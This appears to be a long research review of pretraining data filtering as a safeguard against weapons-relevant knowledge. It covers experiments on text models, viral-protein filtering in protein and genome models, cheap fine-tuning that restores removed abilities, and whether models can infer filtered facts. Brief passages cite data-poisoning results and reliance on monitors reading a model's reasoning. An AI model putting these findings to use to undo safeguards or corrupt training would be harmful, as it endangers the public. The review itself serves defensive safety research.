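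Other experiments also suggest that filtering works much less well when it misses some of the text. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The benefit of filtering dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories stayed in the data. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data and treated the unlabelled half as harmless. The filtered models then did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Starting late has a comparable effect. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective, presumably because the model had already learned from the earlier medical text.

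A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. Such aggressive filtering removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the remaining subjects from what is left. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models filtered this way came closer to the best available trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. The filtering also made models worse at everything for a given amount of compute, so a developer with bad labels needs a larger training run.

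However, the labels do not need to be very fine-grained. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text around it. These filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, although the gap widened as models grew. Token classifiers trained on the output of a weaker classifier could also outperform it, which document classifiers could not.

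The experiment flipped labels at random, but a real classifier's mistakes aren't random, so the experiment may understate how much text on a particular point gets through the filter.

### Larger models and leftover text

Researchers disagree about whether filtering will work better or worse as models grow. The optimistic case rests on several experiments in which the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Besides Rathi and Radford's, the main one is by Roland and colleagues, who trained models with 50 million to five billion weights. Their filtered models were trained on general text and virology papers, but on nothing from the team's collections on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the missing subjects.

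Roland and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences in what small and large models learn. A small model improves at predicting physics papers mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning physics, which a filtered model cannot do from the general text.

Some of Roland and colleagues' evidence is thin because they ran the two largest sizes only once each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also relies on single runs. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models recovered less under fine-tuning, but they used about half a million tokens for every size, which is a much smaller amount relative to a large model's training.

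The pessimistic case is that a given filter may protect larger models less. Larger models learn more from rare examples, so they may need less of the text that a filter misses to acquire the unwanted knowledge. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the training data grew more than fortyfold. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers to get the same protection. But attackers design planted documents to have an effect, so the ordinary text that a filter misses may well be less potent.

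Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They mixed new tasks into the pretraining data of models with four million to four billion weights, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simpler simulation of this effect, small models learned a little each time the rare task appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote the same weights. Larger models had room for both, so their progress on the rare task accumulated.

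In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for facts. They trained four types of model on Wikipedia, each at two sizes, roughly 200 million and roughly 400 million weights. The larger versions were 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, but size made no consistent difference on more common facts.

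The two sides are partly measuring different things. Compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and both get better at learning from rare examples as they grow. The gap between them can therefore widen even while the filtered model learns more from the text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford's results already include some of this learning from missed text. Their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so if the filter missed a constant share, the largest model's training data also contained about 30 times as much missed medical text. Even so, the slowdown kept growing with model size.

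For safety, however, a filtered model's absolute level of knowledge matters more than its gap to the unfiltered model. If a certain amount of knowledge is enough to help someone cause serious harm, any filtered model that reaches it is dangerous. Average loss can also hide what a model has learned, because it could pick up a few important facts from leftover documents while its predictions of most medical text barely improve.

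Rathi and Radford accept that filtering could become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. They argue that filtering would still be useful, because a model without the background knowledge would have to work out the answer at length in its written reasoning, where a monitor could notice. This depends on models continuing to reason in writing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. The experiments that varied the size of language models stopped at five billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues' slightly larger models were all the same size, so there is no published trend for models anywhere near the largest in use.

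### Medicine as a proxy for weapons knowledge

Medicine resembles weapons-related biology in having a specialised vocabulary, a large technical literature, and a close relationship to ordinary biology, which developers want to keep. The comparison between token and document filtering probably also holds for weapons-related biology, since it depends mainly on relevant passages being scattered through other text.

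The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Medicine is a broad field, and Rathi and Radford defined it to include all of virology. A developer worried about weapons would want to remove a much narrower set of topics and keep the rest of virology for doctors and vaccine researchers. The failures in Casper and colleagues' survey included narrow topics of this kind.

Medicine is also a much more common subject. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus as medical, while the documents most clearly about O'Brien and colleagues' forget domain made up about 1% of theirs. Filters for rarer subjects tend to be less precise. When Chen and colleagues filtered out text about actual weapons, their model lost only a third of its lead over chance, whereas filtering medical text reduced medical exam scores almost to chance. The models, filters and tests differed too much to attribute this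 difference to the subject alone, but it is a reason not to expect a thousands-fold slowdown for weapons knowledge.

Good labels may also be harder to get. Rathi and Radford found 600 usable medical features in the sparse autoencoder, but they concede that an autoencoder built on a small model might not have enough features for a more difficult subject. They also wrote and checked the labels using language models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a company training the world's most capable model could not do.

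Finally, the classifier identified text about medicine, so the filter would keep passages that contain no medical terms but could still help a model reason about a disease. This made little difference to the medical exam results, but it could matter more for a dangerous capability that depends on combining specialist facts with general laboratory skill.

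## Filtering viral proteins out of protein models

This labelling problem is much smaller for protein language models, because protein databases record which organism each protein came from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a database can store it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from tens of millions of these strings, much as a text model learns from documents. ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, learns by masked prediction, which means predicting a hidden 15% of a protein's amino acids from the rest.

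A model that does this well has learned a lot about which amino acids can occur together in a working protein. Researchers can use that to estimate the effect of a mutation. They hide the position that changes and compare two of the model's probabilities:

mutation score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A strongly negative score means the new amino acid would be unusual at that position, so the mutation probably harms the protein. Genome language models apply the same idea to DNA. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Predicting the effects of mutations is useful for vaccine research, but it could also help someone modify a dangerous virus.

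### What the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Anyone can download the weights of Evo 2 and of ESM3-open, a model of protein sequence, structure and function, so their developers cannot monitor how people use them. Users can also delete any separate program that screens requests. Leaving data out of training is harder to undo because it changes the model itself.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria in the training data but excluded those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They did not want an open model to spread the ability to design or manipulate human viruses. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the developers, told The New York Times (2026). According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*,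 the company removed virus-related data from ESM3-open's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

Evo 2 was weak on the excluded viruses. It predicted their genomes poorly, and its mutation scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the developers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so these tests cannot show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion.

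Some of a filtered model's weakness on viral proteins might have been there anyway, because protein models are often bad at viruses even when their training data includes them. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 groups of similar cellular proteins for every viral one in the database behind the ESM models. It measures performance by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Perplexity is 1 for a model that is always certain and right, and 20 for one that guesses evenly among the 20 amino acids. For a 600-million-weight model trained on both kinds of protein, the median was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. For cellular proteins published after the model's release, it was only 5.3. The model therefore did much better on cellular proteins it had not trained on than on viral proteins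 it might have trained on.

### Why protein data allow a cleaner test

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026), focuses on the comparison missing for Evo 2. They trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, one model trained on all the data and the others trained on filtered data for the same number of steps.

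Text filters miss some documents, which makes any knowledge left in a filtered model hard to interpret. This is much less of a problem with proteins, because the researchers could look up whether a sequence came from a virus and which hosts that virus infects, rather than have a classifier guess from the content. They had to correct only a few entries by hand.

However, the labels give a protein's origin, and a cellular protein can closely resemble a viral one. A model might learn about the viral protein from its cellular relative. Sequence similarity is easy to measure, so Maiwald and colleagues also built a broader filter that removed every protein sharing at least 30% of its sequence with a viral one. Each filter in the table removes everything that the filters below it remove.

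| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

More than four fifths of what the broadest filter removes is not viral. This filter resembles a text filter that discards ordinary virology along with hazardous material, except that the researchers know exactly which of the removed data is viral.

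### What the filtered models lost

Maiwald and colleagues used three tests, each with viral and non-viral versions. The first was masked prediction on proteins held out of training. The second measured the rank correlation between the models' mutation scores and laboratory measurements from 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others. In the third, a simple classifier used the models' attention patterns to predict which pairs of amino acids far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds.

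The next table gives the difference that removing all viral proteins, but not their relatives, made to performance on viral proteins.

| Weights | Rise in loss | Change in mutation-effect correlation | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | little change |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | little change |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
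| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A rise in loss of 0.173 means the model's probability for the correct amino acid fell to about 84% of its previous value on a typical prediction. On non-viral proteins, the loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because the filtered models gained less from being larger, as in the experiments on text. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins (with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%) and 99% on non-viral proteins.

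That 36% has to come from something other than viral sequences, and some kinds of prediction seem to carry over better than others. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well a protein does its job for the virus) more than predictions of whether the protein stays stably folded. This may be because the rules of folding are much the same in all proteins, but the two kinds of experiment also covered different proteins.

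Models could also learn about viral proteins from those proteins' close relatives. In the smallest models, removing the relatives as well as the viral proteins made almost no difference. At 3 billion weights, it raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, half as much again as removing the viral proteins alone. Larger models were apparently better at learning from the relatives, so a filter that removes only proteins labelled as viral may miss more of the relevant data as models grow.

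Even so, a very small part of the data accounted for most of the measured effect. In models with 650 million weights, the narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161. Removing about one sequence in 900 therefore had 63% of the effect of removing one in 21. The narrow filters also mostly affected the virus families they removed. By the definition used for text, much of the models' ability with viral proteins is localised in the data. Some of it is not, since the filtered models still improved with size.

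These figures come from one training run per model. The runs were less than a third as long as the original ESM-2's, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made the effect larger.

### One family of viruses

Filtering raised the loss mostly on retroviral proteins. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss at 3 billion weights, and the next family for less than 7%. Only 926 of the 5,161 viral test sequences were retroviral. These shares imply an average rise of roughly 0.7 for retroviral proteins and 0.05 for the others, so the overall average of 0.173 describes neither group well.

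The loss in mutation prediction was also uneven across viral families. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six sets of experiments with retroviral proteins, which leaves an average fall of about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had harmed prediction. The correlation fell by 0.294 for another family, but that could be chance because the family had only three sets of experiments.

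They point out that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. Filtering tended to do more damage in families where the unfiltered model had been better, as one would expect, because filtering can't remove an ability the model would not have had anyway. Anthropic's text experiment had the same limit.

It is less clear why the models were so good at retroviruses. Bigot and colleagues found a similar pattern in another series of ESM models. As those models grew from 300 million to 6 billion weights, the share of human viral proteins they predicted well rose from about 5% to 17%, but for retroviruses it rose by roughly 60 percentage points. They suggest this is because cells contain many genetic elements that resemble retroviruses and use some of the same proteins. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter that removed only viral proteins left those cellular proteins in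 the data, and performance on retroviruses still fell more than on any other family. The cellular proteins may help a model learn from retroviral sequences without being able to replace them.

The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter works against any particular threat. Maiwald and colleagues separated out viruses on official control lists of dangerous pathogens. In the model with 650 million weights, filtering raised the loss on these viruses by 0.070, compared with 0.361 for other viruses that infect humans. Neither figure includes influenza A, which they treated separately. The same filter would have looked much weaker on a test set with fewer retroviruses.

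When filtering only slightly lowers a model's performance on a dangerous viral family, the filter may have failed, or the unfiltered model may have been too poor at that family to lose much. If the filter failed, the developer needs a broader one. If the model had little ability to lose, the filter might become useful once models get better at those viruses, but a test on today's models cannot show how well it would work then.

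### Fine-tuning on the excluded data

Fine-tuning the filtered models on the excluded sequences restored their average performance on viral proteins to the unfiltered model's level at every size. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model, not counting the work of finding and preparing the data. Performance on some individual sets of mutation experiments remained below the unfiltered model's, and performance on non-viral proteins got slightly worse.

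Fine-tuning on non-viral data also helped a little. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model on viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on text, fine-tuning on unrelated articles restored nothing, but unlike the non-viral measurements, those articles did not teach the skill being tested.

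The published tests of Evo 2 gave less clear results. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned its seven-billion-weight version on viral genomes excluded from its training data. The model's median perplexity on other human viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55 (guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA would give 4). Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria gave 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On a prediction task relevant to misuse, involving a virus not in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning raised the model's score from chance (0.5) to 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool.

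Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They concluded that current filtering of genome models may not be particularly effective. Fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and even without fine-tuning, simple classifiers can find relevant signals in a model's internal activity.

The "partial" recovery in Evo 2 and the "full" recovery in the ESM-2 models are not directly comparable. Black and colleagues could only measure recovery against chance and a specialised tool, while Maiwald and colleagues measured it against an unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered model is a fairly low bar, since ESM-2 models are poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models. The $80 restored what filtering had removed, which was not much for many virus families.

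### Where the result differs from text

Larger protein models took more computation to restore, partly because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more tokens to restore masked prediction, as a share of those used in pretraining. They had expected this share to shrink with size, as Rathi and Radford had found in text models. The larger protein models did improve more with each step of fine-tuning, but they also had a larger gap to close, which more than offset this advantage.

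Some of the disagreement may come from measuring fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so the share could fall even if the number of fine-tuning tokens rose. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of pretraining data at every model size, so their share can rise only if the number of fine-tuning tokens does.

It is also uncertain whether the number of tokens needed keeps rising between 650 million and 3 billion weights. For the group of viruses that recovered most slowly, restoring masked prediction took between 4.1 and 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) in the smaller model and between 14 and 24 in the larger one. The larger model uses about 4.1 times as much computation per token, so the smaller model would use between 3.4 and 5.9 exaFLOPs to process the same number of tokens. That range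 overlaps the smaller model's actual range, so the larger model may have needed no more tokens. The increase from 150 million to 650 million weights is much clearer.

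## Whether a model can infer what was removed

The filtered protein models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, so they must have learned something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms. If language models can do the same with text, filtering might stop working once they are capable enough. The argument for this goes:

1. Dangerous knowledge follows from general science, which a filter leaves in the training data.
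2. A capable enough model works out what follows from the things it has learned.
3. So deleting the explicit statements will not keep dangerous knowledge from a capable enough model.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who deletes every explicit mention of a hazardous fact from the training data but leaves in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols that hint at it. If a model can infer the fact from such hints, the fact is diffuse in the training data, because the developer would have to delete much of the surrounding science to keep the model from learning it.

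The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true of some kinds of knowledge and false of others. The phrase "works out" also covers more than one process. A model might infer the missing knowledge from hints in many documents during training and later recall it, or it might reason out the answer when asked. A model can also read the answer in supplied text, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. This requires no inference about missing knowledge, so it is a problem for filtering even if both premises are false.

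### Arbitrary and derivable knowledge

Kenya's international telephone code is 254. Someone who knew that African codes begin with 2 could guess the first digit but could not deduce the other two. In contrast, anyone who understands what a slope is can work out the formula for the slope of a line. Much of science lies between these cases. A chemist can estimate a compound's boiling point from those of similar compounds, but needs a measurement to be sure.

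The information left in the remaining text limits how well any model can infer what was removed. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and hints in the remaining text rule out two of them. A perfect reasoner would be right half the time. A more capable model can get closer to 50%, but it cannot do better without new information. If the remaining text contains no hints, even a perfect reasoner can only guess among all four answers.

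The first premise is most plausible for principles and procedures, and least plausible for specific experimental findings. One argument for it is that people discovered all dangerous knowledge without reading it anywhere, so it can be discovered again. But they discovered much of it through experiments whose results did not follow from the science of the time. A model that has only text can suggest what an experiment might show, but it cannot run the experiment to check.

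### Inference during training

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model uses facts from its training that do not appear in the prompt, without writing out any reasoning steps. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One description said that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, but the training data contained no examples of its answers. The researchers then asked the model how Pangolin would answer an ordinary English question and checked whether the reply was in German.

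After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model got at most 6% of the answers right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, it got 17% right. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document about who made Pangolin with another about what Pangolin does. The best score on this version was 9%. Larger models generally did better.

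Berglund and colleagues also noticed that these models could learn a statement without learning something that obviously follows from it. After training on a sentence that identified a person as the mayor of a town, a model could not name the person when asked who the town's mayor was.

The training text in these experiments stated the facts outright. Treutlein and colleagues tested something closer to the situation after filtering, because none of their documents stated the fact being tested. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". Each of the five unknown places had about 5,000 examples, all involving cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance puts a place somewhere on a large circle, but a few together fix its location. When asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one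 56% of the time. It could also often pick out the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

In another task, each document recorded one toss of a biased coin, so a filter that searched for documents stating the bias would have found nothing to remove. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' answers about the bias were rarely correct, but the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers were enough to classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

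Performance fell as the hidden information became more complex. GPT-3.5 could usually define a simple function such as x + 14 after seeing only its inputs and outputs, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. The researchers still concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

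The experiments were also easier than recovering filtered knowledge in two ways. The models trained on thousands of short documents in much the same format, all bearing on a few unknowns, whereas hints about a deleted fact would be rare and mixed with irrelevant text. The models had also already learned a great deal about Paris, and only had to learn that "City 50337" was another name for it. After filtering, a model would lack comparable knowledge of the removed subject. However, the models also learned functions such as x + 883, which were probably rare in their earlier training data, so they did more than attach new names to familiar things.

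Later experiments on newer models had similarly mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on facts about fictitious chatbots and then on examples of one chatbot's behaviour. It could infer which chatbot had produced some behaviours but not others, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained on insecure code and could report that its code was insecure, and another that was trained on nineteenth-century bird names and behaved as if it lived in that century. These models generalised far beyond their narrow training data, but they acquired a tendency or a persona rather than a body of technical knowledge.

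Such inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and argued that a single mechanism produces both correct generalisation and invented facts. The models associate concepts that occur together, and the resulting inference is true only if the concepts are actually related. A filtered model might therefore fill the gap in its knowledge with confident mistakes, and its answers would be of little use to someone who could not tell which were right.

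The most direct evidence comes from the filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model trained on plenty of general biology, yet it scored no better than chance when rating each answer to the WMDP questions separately, so it evidently did not infer much of what the filter had removed. But the model was small, and both the chatbot and the city experiments suggest that the ability to infer missing information improves with scale. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these experiments. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter, and how much data that would take.

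### Learning grammar from related sentences

Grammar is a good test of derivable knowledge because its rules overlap, so a model trained without one construction might still learn it from similar ones. Researchers can also delete a construction from a corpus without any risk. Sindlinger and colleagues review three such studies, whose results conflict.

Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually comes before a plural, from their models' training data. The models still learned to accept such phrases, apparently from related constructions that remained. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of constructions from 83 million words of Wikipedia and also concluded that models learn from indirect evidence.

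Oba and colleagues (2024) added evidence instead of removing it, and found the opposite. They put invented words into the training text. Some sentences showed directly that a word goes with "herself", as in "*wug* loves herself", where *wug* stands for the invented word. Others showed it indirectly, with more words in between, as in "*wug* helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct examples but not the indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether models in the removal studies generalised, or whether leftover patterns of neighbouring words kept their accuracy a little above chance.

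Their own experiment used far more text. They checked whether models gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect version, so guessing would score 50%. For words like "anymore", removing the relevant sentences from the training data lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%. For questions like "Which girls ran?", accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. It also fell to about chance or below for reflexives such as "himself". Accuracy held up only for sentences like "There are few cars", possibly because the filter missed some examples of a construction that is easy to learn.

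The loss from filtering generally grew with the amount of training text, so more of the remaining text did not let these models make up for the missing construction. This counts against the second premise even for rule-like knowledge, although the models were no larger than GPT-2 medium and the researchers trained each one only once. It also shows how easily a model can appear to have inferred what was removed when the filter missed a few examples.

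### Removing facts and names

Most facts about people and places are arbitrary, so a model should be unable to infer them once every statement of them is removed from its training data. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History* using OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and many intermediate versions. To avoid repeating all of pretraining, they found facts that the model had first learned in a particular short stretch of it. They then returned to the start of that stretch, replaced some of the documents and trained through it again.

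First, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the stretch. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Then they replaced every document that mentioned either half. Accuracy on the selected facts fell to about the level of always giving the most common answer, and accuracy on other facts hardly changed, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

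In the first result, the model may have already half-learned some facts from earlier text. The version with seven billion weights had trained for at least 2,000 steps, and the researchers changed only the next 150, so it could have needed little more to get a fact right. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It is a simpler explanation than models inferring facts from scattered mentions, though they may also do that to some extent. The researchers searched for exact names, so they could have missed an article about Paris that mentions French ministers without containing the word "France".

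They also tried questions from science exams, which often ask about general ideas instead of named things. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents ranked most relevant by a keyword search. The larger model's accuracy on the selected questions fell from 81% to 51% on one science test and from 78% to 65% on another, where guessing would give roughly 25%. Early trials suggested that replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 would change little. One would expect these results if knowledge of scientific principles came from a very wide range of texts, but earlier training could also explain them.

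In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, which avoided the problem of earlier training. They used software to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text, and replaced each with a placeholder such as PERSON74. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but not from one document to the next. The models could therefore learn how sentences about people work without learning anything about a particular person. They had between 135 million and three billion weights and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

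On LAMA, a test of simple facts, the ordinary models answered between 12.5% and 40.3% of questions correctly from memory, and the models trained on anonymised text answered between 0.7% and 3.9%. For one model with 1.7 billion weights, the researchers also varied the share of detected names they replaced. The next table gives average accuracy on two tests that relied on memory and on four tests that supplied the relevant information.

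| Detected names replaced | From memory | With the information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% | 44.5% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 47.3% |
| All | 2.9% | 48.1% |

Masking the same amount of text at random lowered the memory score only to 28.7%, so most of the loss came from masking names in particular. The models trained with names masked also did slightly better at commonsense reasoning. Like O'Brien and colleagues' models, they had lost factual knowledge but could still use facts.

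The memory scores exaggerate the effect, however, because Cohen and colleagues normally anonymised the test questions too, and no model could answer a question about where PERSON74 was born. They report the same average of 2.9% for a version that kept the real names in the questions, which suggests that the knowledge was missing, but they do not discuss that figure. The software also failed to detect 10% to 13% of the names, but these tended to be rare, and the models apparently learned little from them.

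Models are probably guessing some of the facts that survive filtering. Christoph and colleagues' models recalled some facts whose two halves never appeared together in the text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Christoph's team attributed this to the models' bias towards certain answers and to transfer from related facts. For example, a model could guess a person's nationality from the form of their name. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model got roughly 160 facts right that the unfiltered model had got wrong. They suggest that removing text about Warsaw stopped the model from giving Warsaw as the capital of other countries, which let it answer Prague for the Czech Republic. Comparing only the models' total correct answers would therefore understate how many facts the filtered model lost.

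These experiments support filtering for arbitrary facts, provided the filter is thorough. The model did not learn the associated facts when the researchers removed nearly every mention of a name, but it often still learned a fact when they removed only the sentences or documents that seemed to state it. Replacing names would not remove a procedure, however, because instructions can make sense without naming any person or place.

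### Reasoning when asked

A model that did not infer something during training might still work it out when answering a question, especially if it can write down intermediate steps. *Omanic* (2026) tests models on questions that require several steps. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 39.5% to 66.9% and that of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 25.7% to 56.4%, but Qwen3-32B gained less than three points. The experiments on out-of-context reasoning did not allow written reasoning, so the failures they found understate what a model can do when it can write out its steps.

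Written reasoning helps most when the answer can be derived. A model that had never seen the slope formula could probably derive it from the definition of slope, but it could not work out a telephone code by reasoning, however long it tried. For experimental findings, reasoning might at best produce a list of plausible answers, which would be more useful to someone who can test each one than to someone who has to trust the first.

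A model is also less likely to infer a whole procedure correctly if the procedure has many steps. If there are ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of inferring each one correctly, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A person who could see which step had failed could ask again, so the calculation underestimates how often a model would succeed with feedback.

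Rathi and Radford hope that a monitor would notice the reasoning, but this applies only to this kind of inference. If the model infers something during training, nobody sees it happen, and the model may later state it in a short, direct answer.

### What dangerous capabilities need

Whether a model can infer a dangerous capability from the data left after filtering depends on what the capability consists of. Part of it is specialist facts, which filtering removes best. Many of these are experimental findings that nobody could have deduced. Another part is general scientific principles and standard laboratory methods. A model hardly needs to infer these, because a filter that keeps ordinary biology texts keeps them too.

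Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on knowledge that people seldom write down. For example, an experienced biologist can often tell at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy. People usually learn such things by practising alongside someone who already knows them. Because little of this knowledge is in text, a filter can remove little of it, and a model trained on unfiltered data will not learn much of it either.

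It is unclear how far this limits what models can contribute. o3 did well on virology troubleshooting questions, so either people have written down more practical knowledge than one might expect, or models can reconstruct some of it from protocols and reports of failed experiments. But novices in the 2025 laboratory trial were no more likely to finish when they had access to models.

Filtering could still block a capability that depends on arbitrary facts, however well the model reasons. Filtering out specialist facts will achieve much less if the main obstacle is skill in applying general methods, and a low score on WMDP will not show which obstacle is the main one.

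## Where knowledge sits in a trained network

Filtering changes what a model learns. A developer with a finished model can only change its weights, and whether that works depends partly on where in the network the knowledge is. Bair and colleagues looked for hazardous knowledge in attention heads, but much of the research on how models recall facts points to a different component.

### The parts of a transformer

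Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer updates it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from other tokens. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", they can carry information about the Space Needle to the word "of", where the model predicts what comes next. Then a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so information accumulates from layer to layer.

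A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron calculates a single number from the token's vector, called its activation, and uses it to scale a fixed output vector:

output of the layer = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

In a transformer's feed-forward layers, the weights leading into a neuron determine which pattern it responds to, and the weights leading out determine what it adds to the layer's output. One neuron might respond to "Space Needle" and add something that makes "Seattle" more likely. Some researchers therefore compare these layers to a look-up table.

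Knowledge could also lie along a direction, which is a fixed combination of many of the numbers in a vector. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is about Seattle". If a feature's direction spans hundreds of neurons, no single neuron represents it, and deleting one would only weaken it.

### Involved, necessary and sufficient

A part of a network is involved in an ability if it contributes to the result, necessary if the ability disappears without it, and sufficient if it can produce the result without the other parts that usually contribute. Researchers test whether a part is necessary by switching it off. They test whether it is sufficient by switching off those other parts, or by restoring the part's normal activity in a run that otherwise fails. A probe that can read the Space Needle's location from a layer's activity provides weaker evidence than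 either test, because the model may not use that information.

Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and the model gives that answer if the score reaches a threshold of 1. Switching off either neuron leaves a score of 1, so neither is necessary, although each is sufficient. If the threshold were 2, both would be necessary and neither sufficient. The neurons behave identically in both cases. The 20 redundant documents posed the same difficulty.

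A part of the network that is needed to recall a fact may also do many other things. Switching off the whole first layer would probably stop a model from naming the Space Needle's city, but it would ruin the model's other abilities too.

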